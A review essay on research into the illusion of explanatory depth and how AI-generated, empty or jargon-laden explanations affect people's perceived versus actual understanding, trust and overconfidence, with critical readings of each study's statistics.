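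These links came from unplanned analyses, and Zemla and Corral's results suggest they are fragile. In their experiment with pictures, students with better memory and more reflective answers rated their understanding lower. In their experiment with true-or-false questions, neither measure predicted the ratings. Memory may help people notice what they don't know, but no study has yet shown that a load on memory causes the illusion.

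### Explaining a zipper and doubting the snow

The usual interpretation, which *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* also gives, is that people rate their understanding lower after explaining an item because they have become aware of what they don't understand about it. If so, failing to explain a zipper should lower someone's rating for zippers but not their rating for snow.

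Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by changing one step. Online participants rated how well they understood six items and explained one picked at random, but then re-rated all six. The items were all mechanical devices in the first two experiments, and two devices, two natural phenomena, and two questions about trade and immigration in the third. The second and third experiments also had a group that typed a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining an item.

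| Average rating out of 7, before and after | The item they explained | The items they did not explain | All items, after copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (240 people) | 3.99 to 3.60 | 3.99 to 3.45 | no such group |
| Experiment 2 (327 people) | 3.47 to 3.11 | 3.47 to 3.03 | 3.56 to 3.37 |
| Experiment 3 (264 people) | 4.07 to 3.86 | 4.01 to 3.59 | 4.10 to 3.95 |

People who explained one item lowered their ratings of the other five at least as much as their rating of the one they explained. In the third experiment, people who explained how a speedometer works felt afterward that they understood speedometers slightly better and everything else less well, and the same happened with snow.

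Copying out a description of a bedroom also lowered ratings, by about half as much as explaining did in the second experiment. Subtracting that drop leaves a decrease of only about 0.17 points for the explained item in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third. Meyers and colleagues report that the difference in the second experiment was statistically significant (p = .046), but they tested for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about .09, which misses the usual threshold. The evidence that explaining lowers confidence in unrelated things is considerably stronger (p < .001), partly because each person rated five unexplained items but only one explained item, so the five-item averages are less noisy.

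More people seem to have dropped out when asked to explain something than when asked only to copy. By the end of the third experiment, 119 people remained in the explaining group and 145 in the copying group. If those who dropped out were less inclined to question themselves, the effect would be larger among those who stayed than among people in general. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effect was smaller in the experiment where more people dropped out.

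They considered two accounts of the spread. People may hold many separate illusions, and failing at one explanation may make them doubt the others. Or the illusion may be ordinary overconfidence, which any humbling experience would reduce. Meyers's doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, reports six experiments and concludes that trying to explain something both shows people the gaps in their knowledge of that thing and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

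The support for the idea that people notice specific gaps in their understanding comes from an analysis in which ChatGPT graded the quality of their explanations. People whose explanations fell furthest short of their first rating lowered that rating the most, but only for the item they had explained. Zemla and Corral found a further hint that people were reassessing particular devices. The devices whose ratings fell most when students saw the parts also tended to have the largest drops after questions about mechanism, with a correlation of .32. A general loss of confidence would not predict that pattern, although the correlation is modest and compares two different sets of students.

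Meyers and colleagues describe an unpublished 2015 manuscript by Scott Roeder and Leif Nelson, in which explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things about as much as explaining something difficult did. Most people can explain how to boil an egg, so failing to explain it is unlikely to have lowered their ratings. In the thesis, by contrast, including common procedures among the items eliminated the illusion.

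### Would ratings have fallen anyway?

Ratings also drop after people copy text, so part of the effect has nothing to do with explaining. One possible cause is regression to the mean. Any rating partly reflects mood and luck, so people who give an unusually high rating once will tend to give a lower one the next time, even if their understanding has not changed. Those who start unusually low will tend to go up.

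Regression to the mean is a poor explanation of the average drop in ratings, because it pulls high ratings down and low ratings up, and these effects roughly cancel out when nobody has selected for high ratings. Meyers and colleagues chose the item to explain at random, and first ratings averaged around the middle of the scale. Regression would be a serious problem if a researcher asked people to explain only the things they had rated highest.

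Other effects of asking twice are more plausible. People tend to give higher answers to a question about themselves the first time they are asked than they do later. They may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too generous, or they may use the extra time to think. They may also change their minds about what "understanding" means after being asked for a chain of causes. Meyers and colleagues tried to rule out this last possibility in their second and third experiments by explaining the meaning before both ratings. The second experiment used the same devices as before, and the rating for the explained item fell by 0.36 points, compared with 0.39 without the instructions.

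The original answer to all such doubts was that ratings barely fell for facts, procedures and stories. That result still supports a real effect, but less strongly, because the thesis also found a drop for familiar film plots, though not for common procedures.

Regression to the mean matters more when researchers ask which people lower their ratings most. Shiffrin and colleagues note that it explains some of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly on a test overestimate their scores the most, and that researchers still dispute how much. It could also inflate the correlation with ChatGPT's grades. Someone whose first rating was too high by chance would have a large gap between that rating and the quality of their explanation, and would also tend to give a lower second rating, even if writing had taught them nothing. Their ratings of the other five items would show no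 such link, which is the pattern the thesis reports. A cleaner test would compare people who gave the same first rating, to see whether those who then explained the item badly lowered their rating more than those who explained it well.

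## Do AI explanations make people more overconfident?

An AI explanation makes people more overconfident only if it raises their perceived understanding by more than their actual understanding. A high rating of their own understanding after an explanation does not show this, because people overrate their understanding of things like zippers even without AI. To test for it, researchers have to measure both perceived and actual understanding, with and without the explanation. Many have found that explanations raise people's ratings, but few have taken all four measurements, so there is less evidence that explanations add to overconfidence.

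People can also overrate their understanding of either the AI or the subject it explains. A loan officer who reads why an AI scored an applicant as high risk may wrongly think they understand the AI, while a student who asks a chatbot how inflation works may wrongly think they understand inflation. Researchers have called both mistakes the "illusion of explanatory depth", but they need different tests because a person can understand the subject without understanding the AI, or the reverse.

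### Thinking one understands the AI

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to an AI that predicted loan defaults. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform. For each applicant, the AI used seven facts about the person to estimate a default risk, the chance that the borrower would miss a payment. It combined the votes of 100 decision trees, too many for anyone to follow.

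The explanations started from 32%, the share of past loans that had defaulted, and showed how many percentage points each of those facts added to or subtracted from the prediction. For one applicant, having three or more dependents subtracted 7 points. Participants saw 16 applicants at a time in a spreadsheet-like table, with red cells for facts that raised the risk and blue cells for facts that lowered it. They could load another 16, or invent an applicant and see what the AI would predict.

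Forty people, mostly students, took part on a video call with a supervisor, and 107 paid workers with university degrees took part online on their own. Both groups rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7 after each stage. A 4 meant they thought they knew which facts mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew how much each value counted and how the facts affected one another. In the writing stage, they were asked to write 50 to 100 words on how the AI makes its predictions.

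| Average rating out of 7, after | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI's predictions alone | no such stage | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing out how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants predicted the AI's risk score for a new applicant by choosing one of five ranges, such as 0–20%. In the other two, they picked the applicant with the highest or lowest score out of three. Participants who guessed would get about 1.86 questions right on average. The online participants averaged 2.66 and the supervised ones 2.85, so both groups had learned something, but they beat guessing by less than one question.

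The online ratings rose by 0.42 points when people saw the explanations and fell by 0.99 when they saw their test results, ending lower than they had been before any explanation. The experiment doesn't establish that the explanations caused overconfidence, because it had no group that took the test without seeing them. People who had seen only the predictions might have scored 2 out of 8, which would mean the explanations raised both understanding and people's ratings of it. The ratings might also have risen without explanations, because people had spent several more minutes with the AI's predictions.

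The test may also have required more knowledge than people claimed to have. Someone who rated themselves 4 was claiming to know which facts mattered most, but that isn't enough to tell whether an applicant's risk is 29% or 45%, and choosing the right range depended on that. Participants' answers were on average 1.07 ranges away from the right one when supervised and 1.22 online, compared with 1.7 for guessing. Some people who lowered their ratings may have decided that the researchers meant something more demanding by "understanding" than they had thought.

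### Is it the same illusion?

Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings after trying to write an explanation, before getting any feedback. The supervised participants did the same. Their average fell by 0.65, and 48% dropped by at least one point. Online, only 25% dropped that much, and the average fell by a statistically unreliable 0.14. More people, 67%, lowered their ratings after learning how many of the eight questions they had got right.

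Chromik and colleagues count both patterns as the illusion of explanatory depth, because in both cases people's ratings fell after a check of their understanding. The name fits the online result less well. The original finding was interesting because people discovered the gap in their knowledge themselves, by getting stuck while describing something like a zipper. The online participants instead learned their scores, and almost anyone would lower their rating after reading that they got three questions out of eight right, whatever the subject and whatever had made them confident. The online participants were overconfident about the AI, but the experiment gives little reason to think that their overconfidence had the same cause as overconfidence about zippers.

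Chromik and colleagues think the difference between the groups comes from effort. Online participants spent 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations and 6.7 minutes writing, compared with 9.8 and 10.9 minutes under supervision, so many may have written too little to notice the gaps in their understanding. This is likely, though the groups also differed in age and in how the researchers recruited them, and people who struggled to write in front of a supervisor may have given lower ratings out of embarrassment. Unlike Meyers and colleagues' experiments, the study had no group that did an unrelated task instead of writing, so some of the supervised group's 0.65 may have nothing to do with explaining.

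Six of the supervised participants thought aloud while they worked, and their comments suggest how this sort of explanation can give people too simple a picture of the AI. Each row of the table explained one applicant, and participants had to work out the AI's general behaviour for themselves. One decided that credit history alone settled the prediction, then found a case that broke the rule. Others remembered striking examples, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, but missed that another fact had contributed. The colours show how much a fact counted for one applicant but not why, which may depend on the applicant's other facts, so someone can read every row correctly and still be wrong about the next applicant.

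People can overrate their understanding of an AI even when it comes with no explanation. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asked 170 students in spring 2023 how well they understood how ChatGPT works, and the average rating was 4.17 out of 7. Then 80 of them wrote a step-by-step account of how ChatGPT produces its answers, while 90 read a university's warning against handing in AI-generated text. The students who wrote an account lowered their ratings, and those who read the warning raised theirs, although it contained nothing about how ChatGPT works.

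The second group makes it unlikely that ratings fell merely because students answered the same question twice. But Elsayed and Verheyen excluded students who wrote no explanation or an empty one such as "I know how it works", and those students may have been the least inclined to doubt themselves. About 36% of the remaining explanations described what ChatGPT does or how to use it, rather than how it works. Rozenblit and Keil had proposed this confusion of purpose with mechanism as a cause of overconfidence. It may also be why a warning about ChatGPT could make people feel that they knew more about it.

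Elsayed and Verheyen hoped that students who realised how little they understood ChatGPT would be less willing to misuse it. Before the exercise, students who thought they understood it better were also more willing to submit text straight from ChatGPT as part of an assignment (a correlation of .40). Writing the account lowered students' ratings of their understanding but did not change this willingness. The question covered only handing in ready-made text, a plainly dishonest use, and the average answer was already low, at 2.90 out of 7, so it had little room to fall. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the exercise would change how people use ChatGPT for other things.

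### Asking without testing

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write a text for each of seven charts of the kind researchers use to explain AI predictions. The charts covered subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. The 128 online participants saw every chart both with and without its text. The text raised agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

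That statement was the only measure of understanding. Participants did not predict the AI's answers, answer questions about the charts or look for errors, so the experiment shows that the texts made people feel they understood more, but not whether they actually did. Truss and colleagues name both an illusion of understanding and real understanding as possible causes of the higher trust, and they recommend that future work test comprehension.

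Zemla and Corral's results suggest that people judge by default whether they know what a thing is for. If so, a text that begins with the AI's purpose could raise their ratings of understanding without teaching them anything about how it works. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to begin with what the AI is for and end with how it helps users, including any gains in accuracy. The text about circuit boards therefore reported that inspectors' accuracy had risen from 88.6% to 96.3% with the help of such images, which is a good reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how it works. Perceived understanding rose the most for this chart, by 0.53 points. However, the chart was one of the two that people found hardest to follow without a text, so they may have had more to gain from the explanation of its colours.

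### Thinking one understands the subject

When a chatbot explains inflation or how vaccines work, it is usually explaining a topic rather than itself, and readers may mistake a clear answer for their own knowledge. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a study of 102 university students, separated the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the text. One group put four questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had fixed in advance. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received only the questions. All the students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote their explanations and then rated them.

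The drop from prediction to later rating was largest among the students who had asked the chatbot. They also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who had received the texts directly. This is stronger evidence of overconfidence than a high rating alone, because the researchers measured both what students claimed and what they could do, and the two diverged. Both groups read the same words, so the quality of the texts cannot explain the difference. Getting them from a chatbot made students more confident, worse at learning, or both.

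The experiment does not show why the groups differed. Students who have just typed a question may read the answer less carefully because they could always ask again. They may also feel that they found the answer themselves. Either explanation would fit the earlier finding that the illusion of understanding tends to grow when people search for explanations online. With about 34 students per group, assuming equal groups, the size of the difference is uncertain, and the experiment should be repeated with more people before anyone relies on the result.

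The design of the chatbot also matters. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 people, nearly all students or recent graduates, to one of four chatbots. The first was a standard chatbot that answered questions fully, as ChatGPT does. The second asked users to explain each answer back in their own words and corrected their mistakes. The third presented counterarguments and common misconceptions, and the fourth led users through a problem step by step but withheld the solution. Participants used their chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a coin-weighing puzzle. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

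People with the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 and scored 1.90 out of 3 on the question about it, the lowest score of the four groups. People whose chatbot made them explain the answers back gave the lowest rating, 4.32, and scored 2.36. Explaining the answers back is essentially the second step of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, and it seems to have had a similar effect on people's confidence while also helping them learn.

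However, the gap in grades on the concept could be due to chance. After correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value for the difference between those two groups was .073, and the test across all four groups gave .156. Differences between the groups were clearer on the puzzle. People with the standard chatbot scored 1.40 out of 4, and those whose chatbot led them step by step did reliably better (p = .002), while the other two groups fell just short of a reliable improvement. The 4.65 rating also doesn't measure how overconfident people were, because ratings were out of 5 and grades were out of 3, and nobody has worked out what grade should match a rating of 4.65. The experiment does show that the group with the higher rating had the lower grade.

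Two features of the study's design limit what it can show. The standard chatbot gave long answers, while the others kept theirs to a paragraph or two and could also produce summaries and quizzes, so any of these differences might have affected learning. The results suggest that a chatbot that gives complete answers may leave students with more confidence and less knowledge than one that makes them work. But every student used a chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether they would have judged their own knowledge more accurately with a textbook.

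### Guessing a score earned with an AI's help

The most widely reported result on AI and overconfidence comes from a study that measured how accurately people judged their own scores after using ChatGPT, but didn't test the effect of explanations. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Participants had to send it at least one message per question, and afterwards they estimated how many questions they had got right. The journal version, published in 2025, is titled *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

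| Who answers the 20 questions | Actual average | Participants' estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.65 | 17.74 |
| People without AI | 9.45 | 11.61 (for themselves) |

Participants overestimated their score by about three and a half questions. The bottom row compares different people. The 9.45 comes from 3,543 people who took the same test without AI in an earlier study, and the 11.61 is what the new participants thought they would have scored alone. If the new participants were typical, they would have overestimated their unaided score by about two questions. So some of the error was ordinary optimism, and AI may have added to it.

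The middle row suggests a simple explanation for the other rows. Participants thought that ChatGPT alone would get about 18 questions right, but it averaged under 14. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most people rarely sent more than one message per question, and Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, adds that they often pasted in the question and accepted the reply. Someone who does that and thinks the AI is nearly always right will expect a score near the AI's. They could therefore overestimate their score because they overestimate the AI, even if they judge their own understanding of logic correctly. If the AI had really gotten 18 right, the same people would have estimated their scores fairly well.

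Dolan reports that the researchers offer the illusion of explanatory depth as one possible cause. A fluent, instant explanation, on this view, makes people feel that they have followed the reasoning. But participants' average estimate of their score was already 15.96 before they started, and working through all 20 questions with ChatGPT raised it by only about half a point. Most of the overestimate was therefore there before ChatGPT had explained anything, though the explanations might have stopped people from correcting it.

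Participants had some sense of which answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, there was about a 62% chance that the person had been more confident in the right one, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Confidence was therefore too weak a guide to which answers to check again. Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (correlation .21).

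Fernandes and colleagues ran a second study with 452 people, about half of whom worked without AI, and promised a bonus to anyone whose estimate of their own score was correct. The people with AI still scored higher than the others and overestimated their scores. The Dunning–Kruger effect appeared only among those without AI. In the researchers' statistical model, people with AI overestimated their scores to a similar degree at every level of skill.

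Neither study varied whether people saw an explanation, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), did. In it, 559 people answered ten similar questions and saw the AI's answer alone, its full reasoning followed by the answer, or a summary of its reasoning beside the answer. The summaries raised people's trust in the AI but did not change their scores compared with the answer alone. Cohen and colleagues similarly found a rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy on visual puzzles, though people can trust an AI more without raising their estimates of their own scores.

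People who work with AI do not always overestimate themselves, either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups, one of them without AI, predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. Every group underestimated its score, by between about half a question and one question. The test was probably too easy to reveal much overconfidence, because a person with six out of six cannot overestimate their score. In the group without AI, 64 of 146 people got either every question right or every question wrong, and most of them probably got every question right, since the group did better than it predicted. The comparison between the groups is therefore more useful than the direction of the error. People who used the AI without extra features underestimated by 0.53 questions and people without AI by 0.93, which would mean slightly more confidence with AI, but a statistical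 test across all five groups found no reliable difference (p = .22).

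## Can an explanation that says nothing satisfy as much as a real one?

Summaries of an AI's reasoning can raise people's trust in it without improving their scores. Some researchers have also tested placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but give no useful information, such as "we recommend this meal because our algorithm chose it". People have sometimes rated these about as highly as real explanations and acted on them as often. But there is less evidence for this effect than its fame suggests, and it disappears in some conditions.

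### Five people at a photocopier

The best-known experiment on empty reasons took place at a university photocopier in New York. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters approached 120 adults who were about to pay for the machine and asked to go first to copy either 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier. The rest heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. A request counted as small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and large if the person had fewer.

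| Agreed to let the experimenter go first | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large request | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For small requests, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For large requests, the empty reason made no difference, while the real reason seemed to help, although the difference between 24% and 42% was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Langer and colleagues argued that people follow a familiar script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, and that they examine the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

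In a second experiment, they mailed a pointless five-question survey to doctors and to people picked from the phone book. Doctors returned it more often when the cover letter had a form they were used to, such as a signed request, than when it did not (55% against 32%). The phone-book group did not follow this pattern (20% against 37%). The researchers suggested afterwards that this group was used to different kinds of letter.

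The photocopier result is too weak to prove that any reason will do, though authors still cite it as proof. Among the small requests, 14 of 15 people agreed after the empty reason and nine of 15 after none, a difference of five people. The blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) calculates that this 33-point gap has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 14 points. The contrast between small and large requests, on which the account of the script depends, is even less certain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19.

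*Mindlessness or mindfulness*, a partial replication by Folkes in 1985, found that people at photocopiers agreed less often when the asker's reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling sick, so they were listening to the content of the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are mindful at some times and not at others. That fits their own data but is a much weaker claim than the one in popular books.

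### An app that plans meals

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in software. Their 30 participants, all Germans with a background in IT, used a mock-up of a phone app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Ten participants got no explanations, ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten got real ones, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and gave the app's certainty about its recommendation.

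The group given real explanations and the group given empty ones had the same median answer to six of eight statements about understanding and trust, and nearly all their medians were higher than those of the group without explanations. Real explanations scored one point higher, out of 5, on the other two statements, which were about trusting the recommendations and whether the explanations made the algorithm easier to understand. None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, and all of them gave the mother's dislike of it as their reason. Four people chose it in each of the other two groups.

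However, the empty text contained an unsupported promise that people would get the best result by following the recommendation, because the algorithm had calculated it. Several participants mentioned this promise when they explained their choice. The groups were also so small that Eiband and colleagues reported no significance tests. If the explanations had no effect, a split at least as uneven as none against four would still come up about 9% of the time.

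A later experiment, in Ooge, Kato and Verbert's *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (2022), gave a different result. The 37 participants were teenagers using a maths website that recommended exercises. The empty explanation was that the site's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. In the real one, students read that the exercise matched their level, and saw an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many other students had needed.

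Teenagers who saw the real explanation trusted the site more than the other two groups did, on a score that combined questions about its competence, honesty, goodwill and transparency. The empty explanation did no better than no explanation, and the group that saw it gave the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. The groups' answers to a single question about trust did not differ reliably. Students may care more about why a site set them an exercise than adults do about an imaginary person's lunch, but both studies had about a dozen people in each group, so either could easily have missed or exaggerated an effect.

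### Chess moves and pension dates

Neither study tested whether the explanations taught people anything. Shymanski, Brue and Sen ran two experiments that did, and published them in 2025.

In the first, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, online workers practised chess puzzles built on two tactics, one of them the fork, in which a single piece attacks two others at once. When they made a wrong move, an assistant showed them the right one. One group got only the move. Another also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third got what the researchers call an actionable explanation, one with information people can use later, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved up to five test puzzles without help. Solving a puzzle in fewer moves and less time earned a higher score. For instance, two moves in 30 seconds would score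 0.129, and two moves in 48 seconds would score 0.102.

The second, *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 participants, 63 in each group. They chose the age at which imaginary retirees should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to collect the most money over their lifetimes. All groups saw the best age after each of ten practice cases. For a person who should wait until 70, the empty explanation was that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The actionable one was that someone with a long lifespan should file later, because the monthly payments would be larger. Participants then completed ten test cases without explanations.

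| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Actionable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, practice score (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess, test score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Social Security, average test error in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people who had practised with actionable explanations did significantly better on the test than people who had practised with empty ones (p = .024 for chess and p = .0025 for Social Security). Their advantage over people who had no explanations was not statistically significant on either test measure. It was significant for the bonus payments in the Social Security experiment, which depended on the same errors but treated all errors of four years or more alike. People given empty explanations did better than people given none during the chess practice, while the assistant was still helping,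 but not on either test.

Afterwards, people rated their satisfaction with the practice and with the assistant, and those who had received explanations in the Social Security experiment rated how much these had helped. None of the ratings differed reliably between groups in either experiment. For Social Security, satisfaction with the assistant was statistically equivalent for empty and actionable explanations, to within half a point out of 7. Ratings of how much the explanations helped tended to be higher for the actionable ones (p = .09), so a larger experiment might show that people notice a difference.

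Shymanski and colleagues expected empty explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but neither experiment found this. The results show only that ratings did not distinguish the useful explanations, not that people enjoy empty ones. In the chess experiment, the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, and the researchers suspect that this annoyed people. They also discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. The chess scores therefore describe only the people who coped with the puzzles.

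Some ratings did correlate with performance. People who made smaller errors on the Social Security test were more satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −.39 with error) and thought the explanations had helped them more (−.32). But the test showed people their errors as they went along, and they filled out the questionnaire afterward, so they may have been rating their own success.

### Technical words and missing steps

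Irrelevant technical detail can also make a poor explanation satisfying. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) had people read about psychological findings such as the curse of knowledge, in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Each finding came with either a good or a circular explanation, with or without neuroscience. The neuroscience was irrelevant to the logic, but people judged the explanations that included it to be better, according to *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*.

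Weisberg and colleagues tested text, not pictures, as *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* pointed out, although many writers have since described their finding as being about the power of brain scans. The same paper found little support for the idea that pictures of brains are especially persuasive. The finding about text has held up better. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) report in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* that other researchers have found similar effects with terms from mathematics and the natural sciences, and that the extra length of the explanations does not fully account for them.

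Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to find out when jargon helps and why. One topic was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was only that crushing the candy can produce visible light. A second version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves, but still did not explain how crushing produces the light. In a third, jargon replaced some of the ordinary words. Other participants read either minimal explanations, which were somewhere between the circular and complete ones, or complete explanations, which described how crushing hard sugar creates static electricity and how the energy it discharges ends up as light.

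| Change in average rating | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular explanation | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal explanation | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete explanation | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

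Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. It never made an explanation easier to understand, and usually made it harder. So people can be more satisfied with an explanation that they find harder to understand.

The researchers think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. People said that circular explanations had fewer gaps when they contained jargon. The same happened when the researchers invented the terms, for example by changing "hydrolysis" to "dryholysis", so readers cannot have been relying on what they already knew. In the experiments with invented terms, the drop in perceived gaps accounted statistically for the whole rise in satisfaction. Jargon also made the writer seem more expert, but this does not seem to explain the rise, because it had the same effect on complete explanations, which did not become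 more satisfying.

Cruz and Lombrozo do not consider the readers irrational. A technical term can be a sign that some expert knows the missing step, and deferring to experts is often wise. But the term has the same effect when nobody knows the missing step.

### True facts about an unfair model

The jargon experiments measured opinions. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, also measured whether irrelevant detail makes people follow a bad model. "Trust junk", a term they borrowed from earlier work, is material that makes a model look trustworthy without explaining how it works. They built a program to predict whether candidates would pass the bar exam, which US law graduates take to become lawyers. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It was correct for 93.7%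 of candidates, but a program that predicted a pass for everyone would have been correct for about 94.8%.

The researchers asked 83 people to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. One group saw only the model's prediction, the candidate's profile and a note about where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar past candidates. All the information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

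People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed 89.3% of its wrong predictions, compared with 75.3%. They were more satisfied with the explanation than either of the other groups, and trusted the model more than the people who saw least. Of the 28 people who saw least, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. Nobody worked out exactly how the model decided. People with more information rated the model as fairer across races (4.8 against 3.9 out of 7), but ratings of its gender fairness, general bias and ethics did not differ reliably.

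Some of the added detail was misleading. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them, which helped hide that the model would fail every Black man. Anyone who did not know the pass rate would also take 93.7% as a good sign. The experiment shows that a display of true statements can win support for a discriminatory model, but it cannot separate the effect of the amount of detail from the effect of choosing flattering facts.

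### Being told that an AI is helping

People may also credit an AI with helping them when there is no AI. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, had 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI monitor their stress and adjust the pace. The screen showed the AI as active for half of the 400 letters and off for the other half, but the pace was random throughout. Some participants had read beforehand that the system improved performance and reduced stress, and the rest that it was unreliable and risky and made performance worse.

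Both groups thought they did better with the AI, estimating their score on average at 142 out of 200 letters with it and 130 without it. They did perform very slightly better when they believed it was on, getting 90.1% of letters correct compared with 89.4% and answering about 7 milliseconds faster. That is a gain of one or two letters in 200, much smaller than the gain they estimated. In this experiment the belief itself seems to have improved performance, which no empty explanation did in the tests on chess and pensions.

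People remained optimistic despite the negative description. The researchers repeated that part online with 90 people, about half of whom had to pass a quiz on the negative description before they could continue. Even these people expected to be faster and do better overall with the AI, although they no longer expected to get more letters right. People may therefore rate explanations favorably partly because an AI is mentioned, which is one reason to use an empty explanation as a control.

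### What an empty explanation must still have

Some explanations lower people's opinion of an AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 photographs that a simulated program had labelled as cats or dogs. Two of the three groups also saw red boxes marking the parts of each picture that the program had supposedly used. The boxes were around ears, eyes and snouts for one group, and around background trees or plain patches of fur for the other. The program was right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the rest.

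The students then predicted whether the program would label each of 50 new photographs correctly, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen the odd boxes expected more mistakes than either of the other groups. They also gave lower percentages than students who had seen no boxes, although the programs had performed equally well. Students who had seen the sensible boxes did not give higher percentages than those who had seen none.

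The odd boxes were not empty, although their effect looks like the opposite of a placebo effect. A box around a tree implies that the program relies on trees, so people can reasonably expect it to fail on other photographs. If a real program worked that way, the box would be a faithful explanation, and people would be rating the program lower because of it. "This move is the most advantageous" gives people nothing to object to. People also know what a cat looks like, but few know whether colliding leptons make candy glow. To satisfy people, an empty explanation must therefore not conflict with what they know.

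To satisfy people, an empty explanation must also read as an answer. The empty explanations in these experiments were all coherent sentences on the right topic, and most of them linked a result to something that sounded like its cause. Shymanski and colleagues think this appearance of relevance is enough to satisfy people, but they did not test off-topic sentences.

The apparent source of the explanation may matter too. *Beyond Satisfaction* summarises an experiment by Liu in which empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. In another, by Lee and colleagues, empty explanations reduced suspicions of bias in human moderators of online comments but not in AI moderators. However, the paper also cites work by Pias and colleagues in which empty explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI than no explanation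 did.

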